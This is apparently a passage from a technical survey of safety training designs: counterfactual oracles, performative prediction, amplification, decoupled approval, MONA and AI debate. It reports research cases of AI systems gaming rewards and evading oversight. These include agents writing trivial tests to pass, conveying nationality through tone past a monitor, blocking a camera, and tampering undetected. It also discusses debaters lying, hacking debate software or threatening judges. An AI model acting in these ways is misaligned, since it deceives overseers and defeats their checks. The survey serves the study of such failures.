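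Everitt and colleagues represent this design with a twin network, a graph that joins the actual world to a counterfactual copy with the same background causes. Let $U$ be those causes, $S$ the actual state and $\tilde S$ the state if nobody had read the answer. The important arrows are

$$A \to S, \qquad U \to S, \qquad U \to \tilde S, \qquad \tilde S \to R, \qquad A \to R.$$

The answer still affects the actual state, but no path leads from that state to the reward. The reward instead depends on the counterfactual state, which the answer cannot affect. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

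Nobody can observe both what happens when an answer is revealed and what happens when the same answer is withheld, so training relies on withholding answers at random. In their February 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe this as a biased coin flip between two modes.

| Mode | Who reads the answer | Reward | Missing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mode | The users | Always 0 | All arrows into $R$ |
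| Reward mode | Only the automated scorer | 1 if correct, −1 if wrong | $A \to S$ |

The oracle's answer can influence the world only in read mode, but the oracle would gain from that influence only in reward mode. The oracle must answer without information about which mode it is in. If its input revealed that people would read the answer, every answer would earn zero and the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate.

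Even without an incentive to influence the outcome, an oracle can still change it as a side effect of its answer. If the bank had a 60% chance of failing with the answer unread, the counterfactual oracle would predict failure, and depositors who read the prediction would raise the chance to 95%.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that withholds answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users can still receive every answer.

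### What the scorer and the other oracles must not do

When Everitt and colleagues shared the June paper on a forum, one reader disputed that counterfactual oracles fix the incentive. The argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scorer and that the scorer measures the right quantity. The reader thought that relying on clever engineering of this kind tends to produce safeguards that people cannot see how to break but that may still fail. Everitt and colleagues agreed that the argument holds only under those assumptions.

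The twin network leaves out the scorer. If an answer could corrupt the scorer's software, the diagram would need a path from the answer through the scorer to the reward, and withholding the answer from people would not block that path. A narrow answer format, such as a single number, makes corruption harder but also limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict questions to ones that the scorer can settle without human help. An answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases where the oracle's answer stays hidden.

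Other oracles can also undo the design. Suppose the regulators withhold the first oracle's answer about the bank, then ask a second oracle and publish its prediction of failure. The bank then fails with probability 0.95, so the first oracle does best by predicting failure too. If two oracles each learn from cases in which people read the other's answer, they can keep each other predicting failure indefinitely. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after withholding the first answer. Withholding every oracle's answer at once would solve the problem, but competing companies would have to coordinate to do it.

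Each oracle must also optimize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, an answer that people read today could increase the oracle's later rewards, for instance by making future questions easier to predict. The path would run from today's answer through the actual state to a later reward, and the zero reward for today's answer would not block it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to talk someone into releasing it. It does not prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, since the oracle in the bank example has only two possible answers and one of them ruins the bank.

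### When the unread world is the wrong one

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecast, a company earns a fixed profit $x$. If investors and customers read a forecast $p$, it earns $0.7x+0.6p$. A small neural network learned to predict $x$ almost perfectly when its forecasts stayed hidden, but its error remained high when people read them. For a company with $x=6$, it forecasts 6, but the company earns 7.8 if people read the forecast.

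A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$, but the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to find that number. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the design because its assumption that nobody would read the answer is false once someone has read it.

How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that prevents the disaster it describes. A forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning is useful for that purpose. But an investor choosing what to buy after a public forecast needs to know what will happen once everyone has read it.

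### Scoring rules for predictions that affect outcomes

One could instead ask for a forecast that stays correct after people read it, called a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that proper scoring rules generally do not reward such forecasts.

Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance that a product will sell out. A forecast of 70% would be accurate, and every 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2.5 points. Under the quadratic score that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their simulations, the oracle scores highest by forecasting 80%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. Its expected score is 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the accurate forecast of 70%. Higher expected scores are possible when the true chance is more extreme, so the oracle can score better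 with a somewhat inaccurate forecast that pushes the chance toward an extreme.

For questions with two possible outcomes, the designer can choose a scoring rule that makes this error as small as they like, provided forecasts have a limited effect on outcomes. But such rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might predict poorly where accuracy matters less. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

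Changing the training procedure works better in theory. Developers can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while they improve the forecast, then update the probabilities to reflect the world's reaction to the new forecast, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts converge to a fixed point. The procedure doesn't reward the oracle for reaching one fixed point rather than another, but which one it reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast.

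Hudson studies forecasts of what would happen under each action a person might take. Suppose a manager wants an order to arrive on time, which has a 50% chance with one supplier and a 25% chance with another. If an oracle reports both chances honestly, the manager picks the first supplier and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first supplier a 20% chance, she picks the second and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56. The oracle can therefore score better by steering her toward the worse but more predictable supplier.

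Hudson proposes asking two oracles and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. If the manager switches to the more predictable supplier, two honest oracles both score better by the same amount, so neither gains reward. The CID still has a path from each oracle's forecast through the manager's choice to that oracle's reward, but the effects on the two scores cancel along that path.

Hudson proves that if both oracles know the true probabilities, the manager takes her preferred action in any equilibrium. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions. Competitive training avoided this and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

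### Predictors trained without regard to consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training may reward or select it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by their accuracy after release. As in supervised learning, no path leads from a released answer to the current training objective. Later observations can go into a future predictor's dataset, but they do not affect the present predictor's training.

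Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this predictor can answer questions about a world in which people read its answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, so a user can ask what would happen if the system announced a particular prediction. An accurate predictor would give the bank a 95% chance of failing if the system announces failure, 10% if it announces survival and 20% if it announces nothing. Separate code, which people can inspect, then selects what to release. Either announcement would probably come true, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which one to release, but the code can follow an explicit rule, such as choosing the less harmful option.

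Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among those with similar training losses and training does not favor them much. They argue that both conditions hold but do not test them on a trained system. The proof does not cover misuse, agents that other developers build on top of the predictor, or several predictors that influence one another. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

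Heitzig addresses cases where any of several forecasts would come true if announced. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the oracle announced it. The rule for picking the number therefore also determines her chance of success, and a capable system might learn to exploit that choice. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, calculated by a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if a reader adopted some part of the set and acted on it.

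The smallest such set can leave out some of the self-fulfilling forecasts. In the startup example, it contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because the founder's chance of success is 40% without a forecast, and repeated forecasts starting from there drift downward. A version that includes all three covers everything from 10% to 90%. If the founder hears that range, her chance of success is about 41%, almost the same as with no forecast.

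## Act-based agents, imitation and iterated amplification

A counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a comparable limit for systems that take actions. His post *Act based agents* (2015) describes systems that aim to do what their user wants them to do now, rather than to reach a long-run outcome. Examples include an imitation learner, which does what the user would tell it to do, and an approval-directed agent, which takes the action the user would rate highest.

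Christiano argues that such agents are robust to mistakes about what people want. Even a system with a crude model of its user can predict that she would not approve of it killing her, and that she would rather be asked than manipulated. The argument is weaker for an agent that searches very hard for the highest-rated action, because the search may find a strange action that its model of her overrates.

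The main drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thinks the user can take days to judge a decision that the agent makes in seconds, and that other act-based agents can help her.

### Three ways to score the same task

In their 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues say in one sentence that act-based agents have the same causal structure as supervised learning, in which a system's answer cannot affect the label used to score it. Whether this is true depends on where the score comes from and when.

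Suppose an assistant helps an office manager choose between two suppliers. It first picks her reading for the week, either mixed reviews of both suppliers or only praise for the more expensive one. It then drafts an order. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be these two actions, $O_2$ her opinion of the suppliers after the reading, and $O_3$ her opinion after the order arrives. The score $R_i$ for each action counts only that action. Developers could calculate it in three ways:

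- **Imitation.** They record what human assistants did in this job, and the system scores 1 for matching the record and 0 otherwise.
- **Advance approval.** The manager reads a plain description of the proposed action and gives it a rating $J_i$ before anything happens.
- **Hindsight approval.** She gives the rating $J_i$ once she has seen the effects, which for $A_1$ means after a week of reading.

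| Design | Paths from $A_1$ to its score | Paths from $A_2$ to its score | Score for mixed reviews | Score for praise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $A_1 \to R_1$ | $A_2 \to R_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Advance approval | $A_1 \to J_1 \to R_1$ | $A_2 \to J_2 \to R_2$ | 6 | 3 |
| Hindsight approval | $A_1 \to J_1 \to R_1$ and $A_1 \to O_2 \to J_1 \to R_1$ | $A_2 \to J_2 \to R_2$ and $A_2 \to O_3 \to J_2 \to R_2$ | 6 | 8 |

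Hindsight approval is the only design with a path from the action, through the manager's changed opinion, to the score. Asked in advance, the manager dislikes the idea of reading only praise and rates it 3. After a week of it, she is enthusiastic and rates it 8. If the assistant still chose the praise but she held the opinion she would have formed from mixed reviews, her rating would be 3. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion. In the other two designs, her later opinion doesn't affect the score for $A_1$.

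The 2019 claim is correct for imitation, because the record exists before the system acts. The system may still change her opinion as a side effect, for instance if the human assistants used to do so. The claim also holds for advance approval if one treats the label as a list of the ratings she would give to every possible proposal, and if that list stays the same while she reads the proposal. The example uses a plain description because an assistant that writes its own proposals could word them to win her over. The claim is false for hindsight approval.

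Scoring each action separately also matters. Suppose the manager rates the draft order 5 after mixed reviews and 9 after a week of praise. If the assistant's objective added up both advance ratings, the total would be 11 with the mixed reviews and 12 with the praise. The extra path is $A_1 \to O_2 \to J_2 \to R_2$, and the assistant would again do better by changing her opinion.

Christiano's own proposal, *Approval directed agents* (2014), leaves open when the overseer rates an action. She might hypothetically have many assistants, a very long time and the benefit of hindsight when rating it. Hindsight would help her notice bad results, but the action may already have influenced her by then.

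### Amplification, with one question

An overseer can't supply useful labels or ratings for a task she doesn't understand. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to build up to such tasks, now usually called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, the overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of the current system. In the distillation step, a system learns to give her final answer directly. She then repeats both steps with the improved system.

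One of their test tasks amounts to tracking a parcel among 64 people, each of whom always hands parcels on to the same colleague. The question is who has Ana's parcel after four passes.

1. At first the system answers at random and is no help. The person looks up one-pass questions herself and finds that Ana hands parcels to Ben. The system trains on many answers like this until it can answer one-pass questions.
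2. For two passes, she asks the system who gets Ana's parcel after one pass (Ben), and who gets Ben's after one pass (Carl). She records Carl as the answer, and the system trains on many two-pass answers.
3. For four passes, she asks who gets Ana's parcel after two passes (Carl), and who gets Carl's after two (Eve). She records Eve. After more training, the system answers "Eve" without any intermediate questions.

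Three more doublings reach 32 passes and a fourth reaches 64, although the person never does more than combine two answers.

Christiano and colleagues added a second model that learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that she doesn't have to produce every training example. In the experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place. The system learned all five test tasks, at most modestly more slowly than a system trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The results show that the loop can work without being given correct answers, but not whether people can split up the questions they care about, such as how to design a transit system.

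### What the new system can influence

In the 2019 diagram, an earlier system's answers to the smaller questions help determine the label, and the new system's answer is compared with that label. Let $Q$ be the original question, $Q_j$ the smaller questions, $B_j$ the earlier system's answers, $\hat A$ the person's combined answer and $A$ the new system's answer. The main paths are

$$Q \to Q_j \to B_j \to \hat A \to R, \qquad Q \to A \to R.$$

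No path leads from $A$ to $\hat A$. If the new system answers "Dan", the label is still "Eve" and the system loses reward. It has no incentive to influence the label, the person or her helpers.

In the 2018 experiments, the old and new systems were one network, which answered the smaller questions while it was still training. Each answer it trained on could therefore slightly change its later answers, and through them later labels. Supervised training scores each answer only against that answer's own label, so it does not reward the network for influencing later labels.

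Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward function learned from the person and her helpers. Suppose the person, with their help, gives a verdict $J$ on each answer the new system proposes, and the verdict determines its reward. The new paths are

$$A \to J \to R, \qquad A \to B_j \to J \to R.$$

The system can now gain by misleading the person or her helpers. If they accept a correct answer to some hard question 80% of the time and a plausible wrong one 90% of the time, the system does best by giving the wrong one. In the supervised version, it would have to match the answer they worked out without seeing its own. As in reward modeling, freezing the reward function beforehand would stop the system from influencing that function through new verdicts, but would not correct the function's mistakes.

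### Errors inherited from earlier systems

A system with no incentive to corrupt its labels can still learn from corrupt ones. If the helper wrongly says that Carl's parcel goes to Dan, the person records "Dan" as the label, and the new system gets full reward for repeating the mistake.

Such errors can build up quickly. Suppose the system learns one-pass answers with 99% accuracy. After each doubling, an answer is right only if both smaller answers were right and the new system copied the result correctly, which it does 99% of the time. If $p_n$ is the accuracy after $n$ doublings, and errors are independent and never cancel out, then

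$$p_{n+1} = 0.99\,p_n^2, \qquad p_6 = 0.99^{127} \approx 0.28.$$

At 64 passes the system would be right only 28% of the time. If both 99% figures were 99.9%, it would be right 88% of the time. Accuracy did not collapse this way in the experiments, possibly because a trained network need not copy the person's method and may find a more direct one. Errors can also enter if the training questions leave out some of the smaller questions, because the helper then has to handle questions it never learned to answer.

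The 2019 diagram shows the earlier systems' answers as ordinary chance nodes. Everitt and colleagues chose not to draw the systems as agents, as with the assistants in recursive reward modeling. This is reasonable if every earlier system learned by supervised training, because its help on a new question cannot affect the score it was trained on. It is riskier if an earlier system learned by reinforcement learning and still receives rewards that depend on the person's conclusions. That system might slant its answers, and the diagram would show only an unexplained error in $B_j$.

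### Decoupled approval

A practical drawback of advance approval is that the agent must wait for a person before every action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to get the same protection without the wait. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the overseer about the other, and it learns only from the rating of the action it asked about.

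Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses the button on a fraction $p$ of steps, its average rating is $1+10p$ when it asks about working and $10p$ when it asks about pressing, so working is rated 1 higher on average regardless of how often the agent tampers.

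This requires the tampering to add the same amount to every rating. If the button raised only the ratings of questions about pressing it, the agent would learn to press it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition. Their theory also requires an overseer who knows the environment well enough to rate actions accurately.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. A network trained on the true rewards served as the overseer and was not designed to penalize tampering.

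| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

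The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched the rate in the last row, which shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from doing so. The agents with plain approval received each rating after their action had taken effect, as in hindsight approval, but each action's objective counted only its own rating. They tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. The paths suggest this behavior, since an action could increase its objective by corrupting its own rating but not by setting up a later opportunity to tamper. The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

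### Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

The training method in *MONA* (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, also scores each action separately. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such a strategy because later rewards count toward earlier actions. With MONA, the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

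The incentive diagrams described earlier show that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence any state beyond the next one. But a path still runs from the action through the next state to the approval. If that state includes the overseer's opinion, this is the path that caused the problem with hindsight approval. The written proposal is stricter than the diagram, since under it approval should not depend on observing the action's results.

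Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of tests that neither agent had seen.

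The second environment involves loan applications. The model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The reward is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The MONA agent came close to 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded it by writing more positive or more negative summaries depending on nationality, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's.

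The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, and the agent still used the tone of the summary even though it earned reward for mentioning nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the episode. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this behavior. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because the agent already knew the trick and so can't have stopped using it through a failure to discover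 it.

### Outcomes, performance and a follow-up

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, instead of having the overseer judge each summary, the researchers gave it to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and based approval on the result. The agent again conveyed nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. Nothing the agent wrote could affect its own later behavior, but it could affect the copy's decision and so the agent's approval.

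The shopping-assistant experiment described earlier, in which ratings given after a simulated purchase made assistants more honest, seems to conflict with this result but concerns a different path. Showing the rater an outcome makes it harder for the system to gain from false expectations, but it also rewards the system for anything it does to produce an outcome that looks good. *MONA* favors keeping outcomes out of the approval and dealing with misleading single actions by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

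How strict to be is partly a practical question. In the comments on the *MONA* blog post, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. Showing the result is probably safe for a click, but less safe for a step large enough to change the overseer's mind.

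MONA also lowers performance, at least by the measured reward, because it does not maximize total reward. An agent trained this way would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before they saw that it was brilliant. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA can still do better than imitation. If approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to collect after the action, a MONA agent that optimizes perfectly does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action instead of repeating the expert's choice as an imitator would.

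The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step. Some agents in the programming task wrote code that recognized each test and returned a stored answer, until a penalty for long programs removed the incentive. The method also does not guarantee that agents will avoid multi-step hacks. An agent may happen upon one in which every step looks good to the overseer, or pursue one because of goals it acquired in some other way.

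In most applications the approval would have to come from an imperfect learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this. In the original project's released data, ordinary agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. MONA agents never did, and 99.9% of their behavior was as intended. Heath then replaced the exact approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one for intended behavior and one for hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

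That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so this one may not have hacked only because it had learned so little. Heath says longer training could either produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

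## Debate as a game before a human judge

Training by approval needs an overseer who can tell whether a proposed action is good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of her when a question is too hard for her to judge alone. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and she decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

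In one example, two debaters are asked where the judge should go on vacation, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters expect to be decisive, not every fact about both places.

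The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below one million. It must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the false total, so at least one is false. Its opponent picks a half with a false count, and they split that half the same way. After 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE this way. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

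### The paths to the judgment

In the 2019 diagram, $Q$ is the question, $A^k_i$ is statement $i$ by system $k$, $J$ is the user's judgment and $R^k$ is the reward for system $k$. With one statement each, the first system's opening statement can affect its reward in two ways:

$$A^1_1 \to J \to R^1, \qquad A^1_1 \to A^2_1 \to J \to R^1.$$

The statement can persuade the judge directly (left) or change what the opponent says in reply (right), for example by making the opponent spend its turn on a side issue. Once the modeler fixes the opponent's policy, the single-decision criterion allows an instrumental control incentive on both the judgment and the reply.

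Every path from a statement to a reward passes through the judgment $J$, so setting $J$ to the value that another statement would have produced changes the reward exactly as much as making that statement. A debater therefore has an incentive to influence the judgment if any available statement would earn less than the best one. A debate lacks this incentive only if nothing the debaters say affects their rewards.

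An incentive to influence human feedback was a warning sign in reward modeling, but debate relies on it, so finding it in the diagram doesn't count against debate. The diagram has no node for the correct answer, so it cannot show whether the judgment follows the truth. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer may be wrong, but they value debate because it helps the user find weaknesses in an answer without waiting, say, 100 years to see whether a climate policy worked.

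### When telling the truth is the best policy

Suppose each debater argues either for the truth or for a falsehood. If one argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood, the judge picks the truthful side with probability $p$. If both do the same, she picks at random.

| First debater | Second debater | First debater's chance of winning | If $p=0.7$ | If $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
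| Truth | Falsehood | $p$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Falsehood | Truth | $1-p$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Falsehood | Falsehood | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whatever the other does, each debater is more likely to win by telling the truth if $p$ is above 1/2 and by lying if $p$ is below 1/2. The diagram and the size of the incentive on the judgment are the same in both cases. With $p=0.7$, both debaters tell the truth and each wins half the time, but a debater's chance of winning would fall to 0.3 if the judgment were the one that would have followed had that debater lied. With $p=0.3$, both lie, and a debater's chance would also fall from 0.5 to 0.3 if the judgment were the one that would have followed had that debater told the truth.

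This affects how to interpret experiments that assign one debater to each side. In this simple model, a judge who is right 70% of the time in such an experiment would train both debaters to be truthful all the time. A judge who is right 30% of the time would train both to lie, so the winning answer would always be false.

The average value of $p$ can also be misleading. If $p$ is 0.9 on 70% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, the judge is right 72% of the time, but debaters that can recognize the questions where $p$ is 0.3 will still lie on all of them.

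In the only experiment Irving and colleagues ran, $p$ was high. Two programs, one of them honest, argued about which digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time against the best lie it could face. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

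### Persuasion and manipulation

A debater can win the judge over with good evidence, with a confident tone or with a threat, and all three are part of the same arrow from statement to judgment. To separate them, a modeler would need at least four more nodes: the facts $T$, the evidence $E$ that a statement gives the judge, the belief $B$ that she forms from it, and other features $X$ of the statement, such as its length, jargon or promises. An arrow from $T$ to $E$ would show that the facts limit what evidence a debater can produce. The two routes would then be

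$$A \to E \to B \to J \to R, \qquad A \to X \to J \to R.$$

Influence along the second route is manipulation, or at least is unrelated to whether the answer is right. A debater can also mislead the judge along the first route by presenting true but unrepresentative facts. Detecting this requires comparing $B$ with what the judge would believe if she saw all the evidence.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring the second route on its own in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias in human judgment, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. They did this equally for the right and wrong sides, and each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage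 points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

A shift that large could make lying the best policy. If a judge would otherwise pick the truthful side 55% of the time, and only liars used these techniques, $p$ would fall to about 46%. Honest debaters could use the same techniques, though, and Liu and colleagues never rewrote both sides of a debate. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. Finally, they did not fully separate rhetoric from evidence, since the longer arguments contained an additional supporting reason.

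### Debates that fail without a single lie

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a model in which debaters never make false statements. The model represents the world as a long list of features, such as whether each part of a machine works. In each of $N$ rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on the revealed features, but ignores that the debaters chose them. Each debater then loses reward in proportion to the distance between its answer and her final belief, and gains reward in proportion to its opponent's distance.

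The true answer wins if it depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose a machine runs only if all six of its parts work, and the judge starts by giving each part a 50% chance of working. All six do work, but the debate has only three rounds, so the debater who argues that the machine runs can show just three working parts, while the other talks about irrelevant features. The judge then gives the machine a $1/2^3$ or 12.5% chance of running, so both debaters do best by answering 12.5%. A more suspicious judge might treat the fact that nobody showed her a broken part as evidence that the machine runs.

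Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two more kinds of failure:

- **Unstable debates.** If the question is whether the number of working parts is odd, each new part can reverse the answer. The judge learns nothing useful until she has seen the last one.
- **Distracting evidence.** A debater reveals a fact that looks damning until another fact explains it. The honest debater has to spend a turn, or several, on the explanation. This is the path through the opponent's reply.

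Debate is safer for some kinds of question. When each argument is independent evidence for or against an answer, the order of speaking doesn't matter and there is a single best answer to give, although the debate may end before all the strong evidence has been presented. When each successive detail matters less than the one before, short debates can be accurate. For example, suppose the answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a list of features. The first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, and each later feature can change it at most half as much as the one before. If each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, sixteen rounds keep the error to at most 1/16.

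The model also suggests a test that a developer can run without knowing the right answer. If letting the other debater speak last would change the judge's final belief by some amount, the largest error possible under optimal play is at least half that amount.

### Why the rewards must be opposed

In the diagram, arrows run from the judgment to both rewards, but they don't show whether one debater gains when the other loses. The arrows would look the same if the debaters shared a reward. The argument for debate, however, depends on the rewards being opposed. Suppose instead that the judge gives each debater a point whenever she finds both answers convincing. Two liars who don't challenge each other each get the point, and neither gains by exposing the other. With opposed rewards, if an honest debater beats a liar with probability $p=0.7$, a liar facing another liar raises its chance of winning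 from 0.5 to 0.7 by switching to the truth.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, because training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, and because the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

The debaters' rewards are designed to be opposed, but they may not stay that way. A capable system might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win every time. It might also bribe or threaten the judge, and Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge only has to believe the system could carry out the promise or threat. Irving and colleagues hope that the opponent would win by reporting such an attempt, and they recommend keeping statements too short to manipulate anyone in one turn. This protection works only if the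 opponent notices the attempt and the judge is still able to listen.

### How accurate are judges?

Judges also bring their own opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate could change those opinions. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned sides on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side, which might be the wrong one.

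| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but training depends on whether $p$ exceeds 1/2, and the evidence for that is weaker. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, or about 100 in each, so the margin of error on 58% is around 10 points. Voting looks like an easy way to raise $p$. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

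Among the language models, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate could also reinforce a judge's mistaken belief. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, but rose from 11% to 21% with a single adviser.

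In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. They note that debate helped most in earlier experiments where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting it. In their own experiments, the judge could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. One model proposed a solution, and another could agree or disagree with it.

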